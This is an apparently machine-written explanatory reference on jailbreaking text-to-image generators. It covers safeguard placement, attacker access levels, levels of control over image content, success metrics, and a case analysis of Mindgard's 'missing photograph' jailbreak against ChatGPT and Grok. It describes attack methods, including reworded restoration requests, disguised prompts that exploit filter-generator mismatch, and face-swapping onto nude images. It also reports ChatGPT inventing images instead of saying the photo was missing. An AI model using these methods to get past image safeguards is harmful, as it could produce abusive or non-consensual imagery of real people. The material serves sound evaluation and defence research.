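# Control over Image Content in Text-to-Image Jailbreaks

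## How image generators and their safeguards work

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Companies that offer these models prohibit some images, including sexual images, gore and convincing fakes of real people, and build in safeguards to block prohibited images. A jailbreak is an input that gets the system to produce a prohibited image despite these safeguards.

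An attacker can get past an image generator's safeguards and still not get the picture they wanted. For example, someone might ask for a violent scene between two particular people in a particular street and get a violent scene between strangers in a field. Researchers differ on whether to call that a success. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a survey by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), describes the goal of a targeted attack as an image that contains a malicious concept such as violence, so the strangers in the field would qualify. *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, by Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2025), counts a prompt as successful only if it gets past the safeguards and the image has the harmful content the attacker was after. How much control the attacker keeps over the picture depends partly on how the generator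 turns words into pixels and where in that process the safeguards act.

### From prompt to picture

A user might give Stable Diffusion a harmless prompt such as "a red bicycle leaning against a yellow wall". Stability AI released this model to the public in 2022, and anyone can download it and examine its parts. Most of the attacks and defences that Zhang and colleagues reviewed in 2024 used it. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced its design, the latent diffusion model.

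The prompt goes through a text encoder, a network that splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a list of numbers for each one. Rombach and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and the other expands the grid back into a picture. If the compression shrinks each side eightfold, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions, so the remaining steps take much less computation. To generate a picture, the program starts with noise in the form of a latent filled with random numbers.

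In each denoising step, a network takes the noisy latent, the step number and the encoded prompt, and estimates which part of the latent is noise. The program subtracts some of that estimate and runs the network again on the result. The prompt influences every step through cross-attention, which weights the tokens differently for each position in the grid, so "red" can get more weight where the bicycle is forming than where the wall is. Earlier diffusion models took 25 to 1,000 steps, according to Rombach and colleagues, while SDXL-Turbo, the fast model that Jiang and colleagues attacked, needs four. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

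The network learns to do this from captioned pictures with noise mixed in. If $z_0$ is the latent of a training picture and $\epsilon$ is random noise, the noisy version at step $t$ is

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows, so that the picture fades and the noise takes over. Training adjusts the network until its estimate comes close to the noise that went in. All the network ever outputs is a noise estimate, and several safeguards work by changing that estimate.

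### Guidance and the random seed

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to make a diffusion model follow its instructions more closely. Their models took a class label, such as a breed of dog, rather than a written prompt. During training they deleted the label from a random share of the examples, so that one network learned to estimate noise both with a label and without. Text-to-image models that use the method learn in the same way, with captions in place of labels. At generation time the program computes both estimates and combines them:

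$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big]$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent at step $t$, $c$ is the encoded prompt, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network with its trained weights $\theta$. The bracket holds the difference that the prompt makes. The guidance scale $s$ multiplies that difference, and $\tilde\epsilon$ is the estimate that the program then uses. (Ho and Salimans write the same formula with a weight $w$, which equals $s-1$.)

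At $s=0$ the prompt has no effect. At $s=1$ the program uses the network's ordinary estimate for the prompt, and above 1 it exaggerates the prompt's effect. Suppose that for one number in the latent the network estimates 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At $s=5$ the program uses 0.2 + 5 × 0.3 = 1.7, well past either estimate. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves individual pictures but makes them more alike. *Generative Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the systems that adopted the method.

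The bicycle prompt doesn't specify the camera angle, the make of the bicycle or the light on the wall. Even with strong guidance, these depend on the random numbers in the starting grid. A number called the seed fixes what the random-number generator produces. The program produces the same picture again if the model, software, prompt, settings and seed are all unchanged. Changing only the seed gives a different bicycle against a different wall.

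A prompt produces different pictures with different random seeds, so it may produce a prohibited picture with some seeds and not others. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, ran Stable Diffusion 100 times on each of 50 neutral prompts that differed only in the name of a country. A classifier found nudity in 35% of the pictures on average, and in over 75% for one country. A single prohibited picture is therefore weak evidence that the attacker's wording caused it.

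### CLIP: one space for text and pictures

Stable Diffusion takes its text encoder from CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for text and one for pictures. Each outputs a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space, and both use the same space, so a program can compare a caption with a picture directly. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

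$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths.

For a batch of $N$ pairs, training raised the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowered that of the $N^2-N$ wrong ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives more than a billion wrong combinations per batch. They first trained a network to predict the words of each caption, but switched to matching whole captions to pictures because that task was easier and trained more efficiently. After this training, a picture of the red bicycle should land closer to its own caption than to "a bowl of soup". It is harder to get the picture closer to its own caption than to "a yellow bicycle leaning against a red wall".

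Stable Diffusion's denoising network uses the CLIP text encoder's output for every token. Researchers also use CLIP to measure whether a picture matches a request. A common measure, the CLIP score, is based on the similarity between CLIP's single vector for the whole text and its vector for the picture.

### How current commercial systems differ

Many commercial systems put a language model between the user and the generator. OpenAI's API reference documents a response field, for DALL-E 3 only, that returns the revised prompt used to generate the image. A newer OpenAI model runs a reasoning stage before generation, as Google's Nano Banana Pro does, and can search the web during that stage, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*. Images 2.6, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has a "complexity" setting that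 lets developers control how much the model plans a scene in advance, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026).

Some image generators are autoregressive models rather than diffusion models. They build a picture as a series of tokens, each predicted from the ones before it, much as a language model builds a sentence. *Obliviate* (2026) covers several openly available models of this kind, including Liquid, EMU3-GEN and Janus-Pro. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes training data and safeguards but not the model's architecture.

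Users can also supply pictures. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, lists one endpoint for generating images from text and another for editing existing images. An attacker who wants an image of a particular person may therefore not need to describe that person in words.

These differences can increase or reduce a user's control over the image. Someone running Stable Diffusion knows exactly which words reach the text encoder. If a rewriting or planning stage comes first, they don't know, and the rewrite may drop a detail they care about or add one that makes the scene come out right. The differences also limit how far older research applies to newer systems. Zhang and colleagues credited Stable Diffusion with over 12 billion images in total by 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion images a week with its products, so they pass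 that total in about three weeks. Outside researchers can't inspect the internals of these systems.

### Where the safeguards sit

| Safeguard | Place on the path | What it works on | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Before release | Training data and model behaviour | Prohibited content becomes rarer, or the model declines |
| Concept removal | Before release, on a trained model | The model's weights | Something else appears in place of the concept |
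| Prompt filter | Before generation | The text, and in some systems uploaded pictures | No picture |
| Guidance away from unsafe concepts | During denoising | The prompt and the half-formed latent | A changed picture |
| Image filter | After the decoder | The finished picture | The system withholds the picture |

A prompt filter can be as simple as a list of forbidden words, or it can classify the encoded text. Either way, it has to predict the picture from the prompt. Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts written by real users and found that Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate pictures even for some prompts that mentioned nothing inappropriate. An image filter avoids this problem because it checks the picture itself. Stable Diffusion comes with an image filter, but anyone running the software can switch it off. Schramowski and colleagues found that a public website, lexica.art,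 was generating pictures that the filter would have withheld.

Guidance can also push away from a concept. The standard negative prompt, as *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) sets out, replaces the empty prompt $\varnothing$ in the guidance formula with a description of the unwanted content, so that the program steers from that content towards the request. Schramowski and colleagues kept the empty prompt and added a third estimate, for a text list of unsafe concepts that runs from hate and violence to nudity and theft:

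$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)-\gamma\big]$$

The term $\gamma$ points towards the unsafe concepts, and subtracting it moves the image away from them. A threshold sets $\gamma$ to zero in the parts of the latent where the prompt isn't steering the image towards those concepts, and an optional warm-up delays the subtraction until after the early steps so that the composition stays the same. The generator doesn't refuse the prompt, so a person who asks for a violent street scene may get the street and the people without the violence. *EGLOCE* (2026) also leaves the weights unchanged and suppresses concepts by optimising the latent during generation.

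Concept removal builds a similar push into the weights. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) starts from two copies of Stable Diffusion's denoising network. One stays frozen, with weights $\theta^*$. The other trains until, given the concept $c$, it outputs

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big]$$

This is the guidance formula with a minus sign, and $\eta$ sets the strength. The edited model then steers away from the concept whenever the prompt names it. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) explains that retraining only the cross-attention layers makes the removal depend on particular wording, which suits an artist's style, while retraining the other layers removes a concept such as nudity more broadly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes other methods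 that retrain the CLIP text encoder instead.

*Obliviate* reports that, in tests on autoregressive models, a higher $\eta$ generally erased more but also worsened FID, a measure of how far generated pictures depart from a reference set. FID worsened markedly on EMU3-GEN.

Safety training is the earliest safeguard. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained the first version on a subset of the LAION-5B dataset without removing images that the dataset's creators had marked as potentially inappropriate. According to Jiang and colleagues, they retrained the model for version 2.1 on data without harmful content, which is expensive because it means training the whole model again. OpenAI filters its training data with safety classifiers. If a system includes a language model, developers can also train that model to refuse harmful requests.

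When a filter works, the attacker gets no image. A model whose weights were altered as a safeguard still returns one, as Jiang and colleagues point out, so someone has to judge what it shows. Commercial services combine the two approaches. For Images 2.5, OpenAI runs a language-model check before the request reaches the generator. It also runs the same monitor on all text and image inputs and on the output.

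OpenAI tested this arrangement with prompts written to produce prohibited pictures. With Sunburst, the one of its two models meant for precise editing, 77.0% of the prompts led to a permitted picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a prohibited picture that a user would have seen. For sexual content, 10.4% led to a permitted picture and the safeguards blocked 89.1%. An automated system that may make errors labeled the results, and the figures hold only for that fixed set of prompts. The card doesn't record how many of the permitted pictures kept the rest of the scene that the prompt described.

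### What an attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights. They can calculate how a small change to the prompt would change the latent, and use this to search for wording. They also choose the seed and the guidance scale, so they can hold the starting noise fixed and vary one word at a time. An attacker with this access can delete a separate filter, so white-box research is most informative about safeguards inside the model.

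A black-box attacker can only send requests and see the results. A hosted service can hide the seed, the guidance scale and any rewritten prompt, but the attacker can compare each picture that gets through with what they asked for and try again. The attacker can also learn from refusals. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user of the gpt-image-2 model reproduces an error message that lists the violation category as "sexual" and the blocking stage as "output". An attacker learns from such a message that the prompt passed the earlier checks and that the finished picture triggered the block.

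A no-query attacker prepares the prompt without contacting the target. (Jiang and colleagues call this setting "no-box"; Zhang and colleagues don't separate it from black-box access.) The attacker works on a surrogate, such as a public text encoder or a language model, and assumes that the target has the same weaknesses. This is a reasonable assumption for Stable Diffusion, because Radford and colleagues published CLIP's weights and the surrogate can be the same encoder that the target uses. It is less likely to hold for a commercial system with an undisclosed encoder and a prompt-rewriting stage. The attacker also gets no images from the target while preparing the prompt, so they can't correct a scene that comes out wrong.

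## What it means to control the content of an image

An attacker controls an image to the extent that their choices determine what it shows. For example, suppose the operator of an image generator prohibits pictures of food fights. An attacker has found a way past the filters and wants a picture of a chef throwing a custard pie at a postman in a library.

### Levels of control

An attacker has no control over content if changing the request doesn't change what appears in the images. The images that get through might show an empty library, a bowl of fruit and, occasionally, a food fight. Some break the operator's rule, but the attacker would have got the same mixture by asking for something else.

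With category-level control, the attacker can choose the kind of prohibited content but not the scene. For example, if the operator prohibits food fights and pillow fights, the attacker can choose which of the two the image shows. An attacker who chooses a food fight might get schoolchildren throwing spaghetti in a canteen, but can't control those details.

With description-level control, the attacker can choose the subjects, actions and setting. For example, if the attacker asks for a chef throwing a pie at a postman in a library, the image shows the chef throwing the pie, the postman about to be hit and bookshelves behind them. If the attacker asks for a railway station instead, the image shows a platform in place of the bookshelves. In both images, the generator makes up the chef's face, so the chef is not a particular person.

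Instance-level control means that the attacker can make the image show a particular identifiable person or symbol, or reproduce a reference picture. For example, the chef might look enough like the attacker's uncle that people who know the uncle recognise him. Putting the crest of a real cookery school on the chef's jacket would also count, as would closely copying an existing photograph.

An attacker can have instance-level control without description-level control. For example, someone who uploads a photograph of the uncle to an editing tool may get his face in every image of the food fight but be unable to choose the other details. A study that reports a recognisable face therefore hasn't shown that the attacker could also choose the scene.

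How useful a given level of control is depends on what the person wants. Category-level control is enough for someone who wants a picture of any food fight, but it is almost useless to someone who wants to embarrass their uncle, because the people in the picture would be strangers.

### Intensity and composition

Intensity is how extreme the content is. The pie might leave a smear of custard on the postman's sleeve or cover him, the chef and the nearest shelves. An attacker might be able to choose the scene but not the intensity, for instance if a safeguard keeps the chef and the library but reduces the mess. Schramowski and colleagues designed a guidance method that can tone down a violent scene in this way. An attacker may also be able to make the pictures more extreme without being able to choose who is in them.

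Composition is how the parts of a picture fit together, including who does what to whom, who stands in front and who wears what. If an attacker asks for a chef throwing a pie at a postman in a library, the picture can include all four and still show the postman throwing the pie at the chef. A judge that only checks that the requested items are present would pass it.

Ordinary users also lose control of composition, even when no safeguard is involved. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which Stable Diffusion struggled to put several objects into one picture and to match each property to the right object. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) reports harmless tests of a later system, which correctly drew a gold airplane with purple wings and a table with a glass top and wooden legs. The system failed three times to draw an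 airplane with eagle's wings in place of its own. The first picture had both kinds of wing. After a correction, the system replaced the tail stabilisers as well as the wings, and after another correction it drew both kinds of wing again.

Newer systems probably make fewer of these mistakes. OpenAI claims significantly better instruction following in *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a safety document for a model from April 2026. This is the company's own assessment, and it concerns ordinary requests rather than jailbreaks.

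A wrong composition after a jailbreak may therefore have nothing to do with the jailbreak, since the generator might have made the same mistake with the original request if no filter had blocked it. Researchers who can switch off the safeguards can test this by running the original request and comparing the results.

### Three conditions for a jailbreak

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, give a formal definition of a jailbreak that includes a match with the attacker's request. The attacker starts from a target prompt $p_t$, which describes the picture they want, and looks for an adversarial prompt $p_{adv}$ that gets past the safeguards. If $M(p)$ is the picture that the model generates from a prompt $p$, the adversarial prompt has to satisfy

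$$C\big(p_{adv},M(p_{adv})\big)=1,\qquad f\big(M(p_{adv}),p_t\big)\ge\tau_1,\qquad S\big(M(p_{adv})\big)\ge\tau_2$$

The left condition is evasion. The safety filter $C$ checks both the prompt and the picture and outputs 1 if it lets them through. The middle condition is similarity. The function $f$ measures how close the picture is to the target prompt, and the result must reach a threshold $\tau_1$. The right condition is harmfulness. The function $S$ scores how "NSFW" the picture is ("not safe for work", the field's usual label for sexual, violent and similar content), and $\tau_2$ is the lowest score that counts as harmful.

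The similarity condition compares the picture with the target prompt, not with the adversarial prompt that the attacker sent. A picture can therefore match the adversarial prompt perfectly and still fail the condition, if disguising the target prompt removed the content the attacker wanted.

Each condition rules out a different kind of false success:

| Condition dropped | What can then count as a success | Food-fight example |
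|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A harmful, matching picture that the attacker never receives | The generator makes the right picture and the image filter withholds it |
| Similarity | Any harmful picture that gets through | Schoolchildren throw spaghetti in a canteen |
| Harmfulness | A permitted picture that resembles the request | The chef and the postman stand in the library, and the pie stays on its plate |

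Without the evasion condition, a test measures what the generator can produce, which may be more than an attacker can obtain. Without the similarity condition, an attacker could have a high success rate while controlling only the category of the image, or nothing about it. The harmfulness condition is needed because a picture can resemble a prohibited request and still be harmless. For example, Zheng and colleagues point out that a picture of a clothed person can score well for similarity to a request for a nude one. Checking only evasion gives the bypass rate, which counts the bowl of fruit as a success.

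A picture can meet all three conditions and still not show what the attacker wanted. $S$ takes only the picture, so it can't check whether the harm shown is the harm the attacker requested. Suppose nobody throws a pie at the postman, who is chatting with the chef in the library while two children throw jelly in the background. The picture resembles the request closely enough to pass $f$, and it passes $S$ because it contains a food fight.

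The definition also leaves $f$ and $\tau_1$ open, and these determine which level of control it requires. Any food fight might be similar enough under a low threshold, while only the requested scene would pass under a high threshold and a measure that is sensitive to who does what. The target is a piece of text, which usually isn't enough to judge instance-level control. The words "my uncle" don't specify what the uncle looks like, so a judge would need a photograph of him for comparison.

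Zheng and colleagues say that the conditions often compete. The words that most clearly state what the attacker wants are also the ones a prompt filter is most likely to catch, while a vaguer prompt leaves more of the picture to the generator. A success rate that covers only some of the conditions can hide this trade-off. *JANUS* itself includes evasion and harmfulness in its attack success rate and reports similarity separately as a CLIP score.

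### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Researchers often use "targeted" for attacks that give the attacker less control than choosing the picture. Zhang and colleagues divide attacks on image generators into untargeted and targeted ones.

An untargeted attack starts with a harmless prompt and the picture that it produces. The attacker makes a small change to the prompt so that the new picture means something different, and any different meaning will do. In one method that Zhang and colleagues review, the attacker looks for a change that makes an image classifier stop giving the picture its old label. Another method adds a meaningless five-character word to the prompt. To choose the word, the attacker minimises

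$$\cos\big(E(x_{adv}),E(x_{clean})\big)$$

where $E$ is the CLIP text encoder, $x_{clean}$ is the original prompt and $x_{adv}$ is the changed one. This moves the encoded prompt away from its original meaning without choosing where it ends up. A request for a red bicycle might produce a boat or a kitchen. Researchers use these attacks to test whether a generator copes with typing errors and other noise. They aren't jailbreaks, since the new picture doesn't have to be prohibited.

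A targeted attack only has to get a picture containing a malicious concept past the safeguards. The spaghetti in the canteen would count, so an attacker with only category-level control can succeed. An attacker may lack even that control, as when a jailbreak produces food fights whether the attacker asks for a food fight or a pillow fight.

The term makes more sense for image classifiers, which output a label. In a targeted attack on a classifier, the attacker picks a wrong label in advance, such as "ostrich" for a photograph of a bus, and makes the classifier output it. The attacker has then chosen the whole output. A generated image has many more details, and choosing a category such as "violence" determines few of them.

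To interpret the success rate of a targeted attack, a reader needs to know what the target was. The same rate would mean very different things for attacks that target a category, a described scene, or a particular person.

### The steering effect

To show control, a researcher has to change the request and see whether the pictures change with it. The steering effect measures this. Both the term and its definition are this reference's own. For a target $A$ and an alternative target $B$,

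$$\text{steering effect}=P(\text{picture shows }A\mid A\text{ requested})-P(\text{picture shows }A\mid B\text{ requested})$$

Control over content $A$ is measured in percentage points, as the match rate for $A$ minus the rate at which $A$ appears when the attacker asks for $B$.

In a hypothetical test, a researcher uses a jailbreak 100 times to request a picture of a chef throwing a pie at a postman in a library. Of the 100 pictures, 60 show some kind of food fight and count as harmful, and 15 of those 60 show the requested scene. The researcher then uses the same jailbreak 100 times to request a different food fight, between two gardeners in a greenhouse. Of these pictures, 12 still show the chef throwing a pie at the postman in the library.

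| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, counting any harmful picture | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Match rate | 15 of 100 | 15% |
| Rate of the same scene when the other one is requested | 12 of 100 | 12% |
| Steering effect | 15% − 12% | 3 percentage points |

The 60% figure shows that the jailbreak often produces prohibited pictures. Only a quarter of those pictures show what the attacker asked for. Most of these matches would have appeared without the request, because the generator or the jailbreak, for some reason, tends to produce chefs and libraries.

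Even the 3-point difference might be due to chance rather than steering. With 100 attempts for each request, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +12 points. The researcher would need roughly 1,000 attempts for each request to distinguish a difference of this size from chance.

Now suppose the scene had appeared only once when the researcher requested the greenhouse. The match rate would still be 15%, but the steering effect would be 14 points. The jailbreak would fail most of the time, but the attacker would have real influence over the pictures. The match rate alone can't distinguish these two cases.

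The comparison is fair only if the target is the only thing that changes, so the system, settings, form of the jailbreak and judge must stay the same. On an open model, the researcher can also use the same random seeds for both requests.

The choice of $B$ determines which level of control the test can detect. To test category-level control, $A$ could be food fights and $B$ pillow fights. For description-level control, both targets should be food fights, with different people and places. For instance-level control, the scene should stay the same and only the identity should change, from the attacker's uncle to another man. A large steering effect between a food fight and a bowl of fruit is evidence of control over the category, but very little evidence of control over the scene. Running the test in both directions also helps, because requests for chefs might work well while requests for gardeners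 have no effect.

The steering effect measures only whether the request caused the picture to match it, so a jailbreak with a small steering effect can still be harmful. If 90% of the pictures show the chef and the postman whatever the attacker requests, the steering effect is close to zero, but an attacker who wants that scene still gets it in 90% of attempts.

### Mindgard's missing photograph

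In a 2026 jailbreak, the attacker got violent and sexual images without choosing a scene. The method began with a request that X users were sharing, which asked a chatbot to restore a photograph but included no photograph. ChatGPT sometimes invented a picture instead of pointing out that the photograph was missing. Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, got the violent and sexual images by slightly changing the wording. A BBC report, republished by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, identified the model as GPT-5.4 and withheld the wording. In July, Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* reported that the approach also worked on other image generators, including SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok.

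Mindgard says that its researchers never asked for the subject matter and that ChatGPT produced it "of its own volition". ChatGPT didn't need a will to do this, because the request didn't specify a subject and the system had to supply one. The researchers also hinted at the intensity without naming a scene. According to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026), the altered version of the request implied that the missing picture was extremely graphic.

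By the definitions above, the researchers had no description-level control. Whether they had category-level control depends on how broad a category can be. If "graphic images" counts as one category, they seem to have been able to get it on request. If violence and sexual content are separate categories, they couldn't choose between them, since the same approach produced violent images, sexual images, and images that combined the two.

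The pictures met two of the three conditions in *JANUS*, evasion and harmfulness. The third, similarity, can't be applied because the request described no scene, so there was no target prompt to compare the pictures with. A definition that requires similarity suits attackers who know what image they want, but it would exclude this case, which most people would readily call a jailbreak.

It is also unclear how much the altered wording contributed. The Indian Express reports Mindgard's finding that the original viral request already led to many highly sexualised pictures. When a journalist tried the original request for Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, ChatGPT kept pointing out that the image was missing until the journalist uploaded a blank white one. It then invented pictures that were weird and sometimes disgusting.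 Google's Gemini invented pictures without any upload. Most were strange but fairly harmless, though the third seemed to the journalist to border on the illegal. If unaltered requests sometimes produce prohibited pictures, the effect of the alteration is the difference between the rates at which altered and unaltered requests produce them, and nobody has published either rate.

The person who sent the requests didn't choose the style of the pictures, which differed between ChatGPT and Grok. Mindgard describes ChatGPT's as realistic and amateurish, like leaked photographs or phone footage. It compares Grok's violent pictures to horror films and its sexual ones to studio photography, and considers Grok's pictures less degrading overall. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* also reports that Grok's pictures looked more stylised. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, suggested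 to Axios that the two models may have been trained on different material. This is plausible, but the training data isn't public, and a chatbot that writes or rewrites the prompt before the image is generated could also affect the style.

OpenAI told the BBC it had added further safeguards against this type of prompt. Mindgard had alerted the company in May and received only an automated response. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is also working on having ChatGPT ask for the missing image. This would address the problem more directly than a filter, because the system would no longer have to invent a subject. Mindgard says small changes to the wording still produced concerning pictures, and it reported in July that the behaviour persisted. It suspects OpenAI added a simple classifier, but it has no inside knowledge of the fix.

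There is good evidence that the jailbreak worked on ChatGPT at least some of the time. BBC journalists saw how the researchers prompted it and some of the pictures, and OpenAI acted on the report. The evidence for Grok is weaker. Axios reviewed the prompt and a video of it working, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. SpaceXAI didn't comment.

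These examples don't give a success rate, because Mindgard selected them and didn't say how many attempts it made, how many were refused or how many pictures were harmless. Mindgard sells security testing, so it has a commercial reason to show the most alarming results. The comparison between ChatGPT and Grok is especially weak, because a few striking pictures from each system can't establish what either usually produces. Malwarebytes also cites a separate test that does include the number of prompts. In that test, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%), and for 29 of 43 (67%) in a follow-up five days later.

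To measure control, Mindgard would have had to name different subjects in otherwise identical requests, label every picture and count how often each subject appeared. Garraghan told Axios that the technique could be adapted to make deepfakes of particular people. That would be instance-level control, which the pictures of invented people don't demonstrate. Mindgard has stronger evidence from a different technique, in which the researchers chose whose face appeared. In February it reported getting nude images from ChatGPT and then swapping in the faces of public figures. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the researchers later showed the BBC a new image they had made with an alternative approach.

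## How harmful outputs are counted

Mindgard published striking examples but no success rate. To calculate one, a researcher has to decide what counts as an attempt and who judges the pictures. Either decision can change the rate severalfold for the same pictures.

### Four rates from one test

Suppose a system prohibits pictures of food fights. A researcher writes ten jailbreak prompts and submits each one four times. The filters block 10 of the 40 requests, and the other 30 each return a picture. Six of those pictures, from four different prompts, show a food fight.

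| Rate | What the researcher counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate | Requests that return any picture | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Per-image ASR | Requests that return a food fight | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Per-prompt ASR, one picture each | Prompts whose first picture shows a food fight | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Best-of-4 ASR | Prompts with a food fight in at least one of four pictures | 4 of 10 (40%) |

The researcher could also leave out the blocked requests, which would raise the per-image ASR to 6 of 30, or 20%. A reader who sees only the 75% figure would judge the jailbreak very differently from one who sees only the 10% figure.

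Best-of-$k$ ASR counts a prompt as successful if at least one of its $k$ pictures is harmful, so it rises with the number of tries. If each picture has the same chance $p$ of being harmful, independently of the others, then

$$\text{best-of-}k\text{ ASR}=1-(1-p)^k$$

If each picture independently has a 5% chance ($p$) of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful picture is 14% with three pictures, 19% with four, 40% with ten and 79% with thirty. The rate rises only because more pictures are generated, since $p$ stays the same.

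Pictures from the same prompt usually aren't independent. If one prompt in twenty always produced a food fight and the others never did, the rate would stay at 5% however many pictures the researcher requested. Most real tests fall between this case and full independence, so a reader needs the results for each prompt to convert one rate into another.

Best-of-$k$ is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can easily retry. But it counts a prompt as successful once any harmful picture appears, and an attacker who wants the chef and the postman in the library may need many more tries to get that picture.

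### High bypass rates with few harmful pictures

A prompt filter classifies a prompt as safe or unsafe, while the generator produces an image from it, and the two usually have different encoders. *Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) calls this mismatch the filter-generator discrepancy. An attacker can exploit it by disguising a prompt so that the filter classifies it as safe but the generator still draws the prohibited content. If the disguise also stops the generator from drawing that content, the prompt passes the filter but the image is harmless.

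Li and colleagues tested six attacks on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, including their own, FGD-Jail. Their bypass rate is the share of prompts that get past the filter and return a picture. Their ASR also requires an image classifier to label the picture unsafe. They report the ASR for one picture per prompt and for the best of four, under two classifiers, MHSC and Q16. Four of the attacks show how much the rates can differ:

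| Attack | Bypass rate | MHSC, one picture | MHSC, best of four | Q16, one picture | Q16, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 100% | 0% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| DACA | 93.3% | 0% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 13.3% |
| U3-Attack | 82.2% | 0% | 17.8% | 4.4% | 35.6% |
| FGD-Jail | 93.3% | 22.2% | 26.7% | 22.2% | 40.0% |

Every MMA-Diffusion prompt got through, but MHSC found no harmful pictures when each prompt had one try, so the bypass rate was 100% and the ASR was 0%. Li and colleagues write that prompts from MMA-Diffusion and DACA pass moderation "while almost never producing unsafe images". This fits the MHSC results for single pictures, but with four pictures per prompt, Q16 flagged a third of MMA-Diffusion's prompts. The attack's ASR is 0%, 13% or 33%, depending on the classifier and the number of pictures.

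The sample was probably only 45 prompts, because every percentage in these results is a multiple of 1/45. If so, a single prompt changes a rate by 2.2 points. Zero successes in 45 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

Retrying helped some attacks more than others. Under MHSC, FGD-Jail's success rate rose only from 22% for one picture to 27% for the best of four. If the pictures were independent, it would have risen to 63%, so success seems to depend mostly on the prompt, and retrying a failed prompt adds little. U3-Attack's rate rose from 0% to 18%, which suggests that chance variation between pictures matters more for that attack.

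Li and colleagues also ran 150 prompts on systems they built by putting one of two prompt filters in front of one of three Stable Diffusion models. ShieldGemma, a filter built on a language model, let through 32% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts. This bypass rate was the same for all three generators because the filter checks only the prompt, so it doesn't show how often each generator produced a harmful picture. With four pictures per prompt, MHSC found a harmful picture for 31% of the prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is nearly all of those that passed the filter. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 it found one for only 13%, fewer than half of those that passed.

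Li and colleagues think that some attacks lose the visual concept while hiding it from the filter. On a commercial service, the safeguards may also be turning harmful requests into permitted pictures. When OpenAI tested GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, 79.4% of the adversarial prompts led to a permitted picture and 1.41% led to a prohibited picture that a user would have seen. Counting both outcomes as bypasses would give a bypass rate of 80.8%, about 57 times the rate of prohibited pictures that a user would have seen.

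### What the judges detect

Researchers use judges that detect different things. NudeNet is an open-source network that detects nudity but not violence. Q16 uses CLIP to detect inappropriate content in general. LAION's CLIP-NSFW also uses CLIP, and scores how likely a picture is to be NSFW. A vision-language judge is a general model that takes a picture and written instructions, so the researcher can specify what counts as a violation. The researcher could also ask it whether the picture shows the requested scene, but that isn't needed to judge harm.

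A judge can make two kinds of mistake, flagging harmless pictures and missing harmful ones. Precision and recall measure them separately:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{harmful pictures flagged}}{\text{all pictures flagged}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{harmful pictures flagged}}{\text{all harmful pictures}}$$

A judge can get perfect recall by flagging every image, but its precision will be poor. If it flags only the most obvious case, its precision is perfect and its recall is very low.

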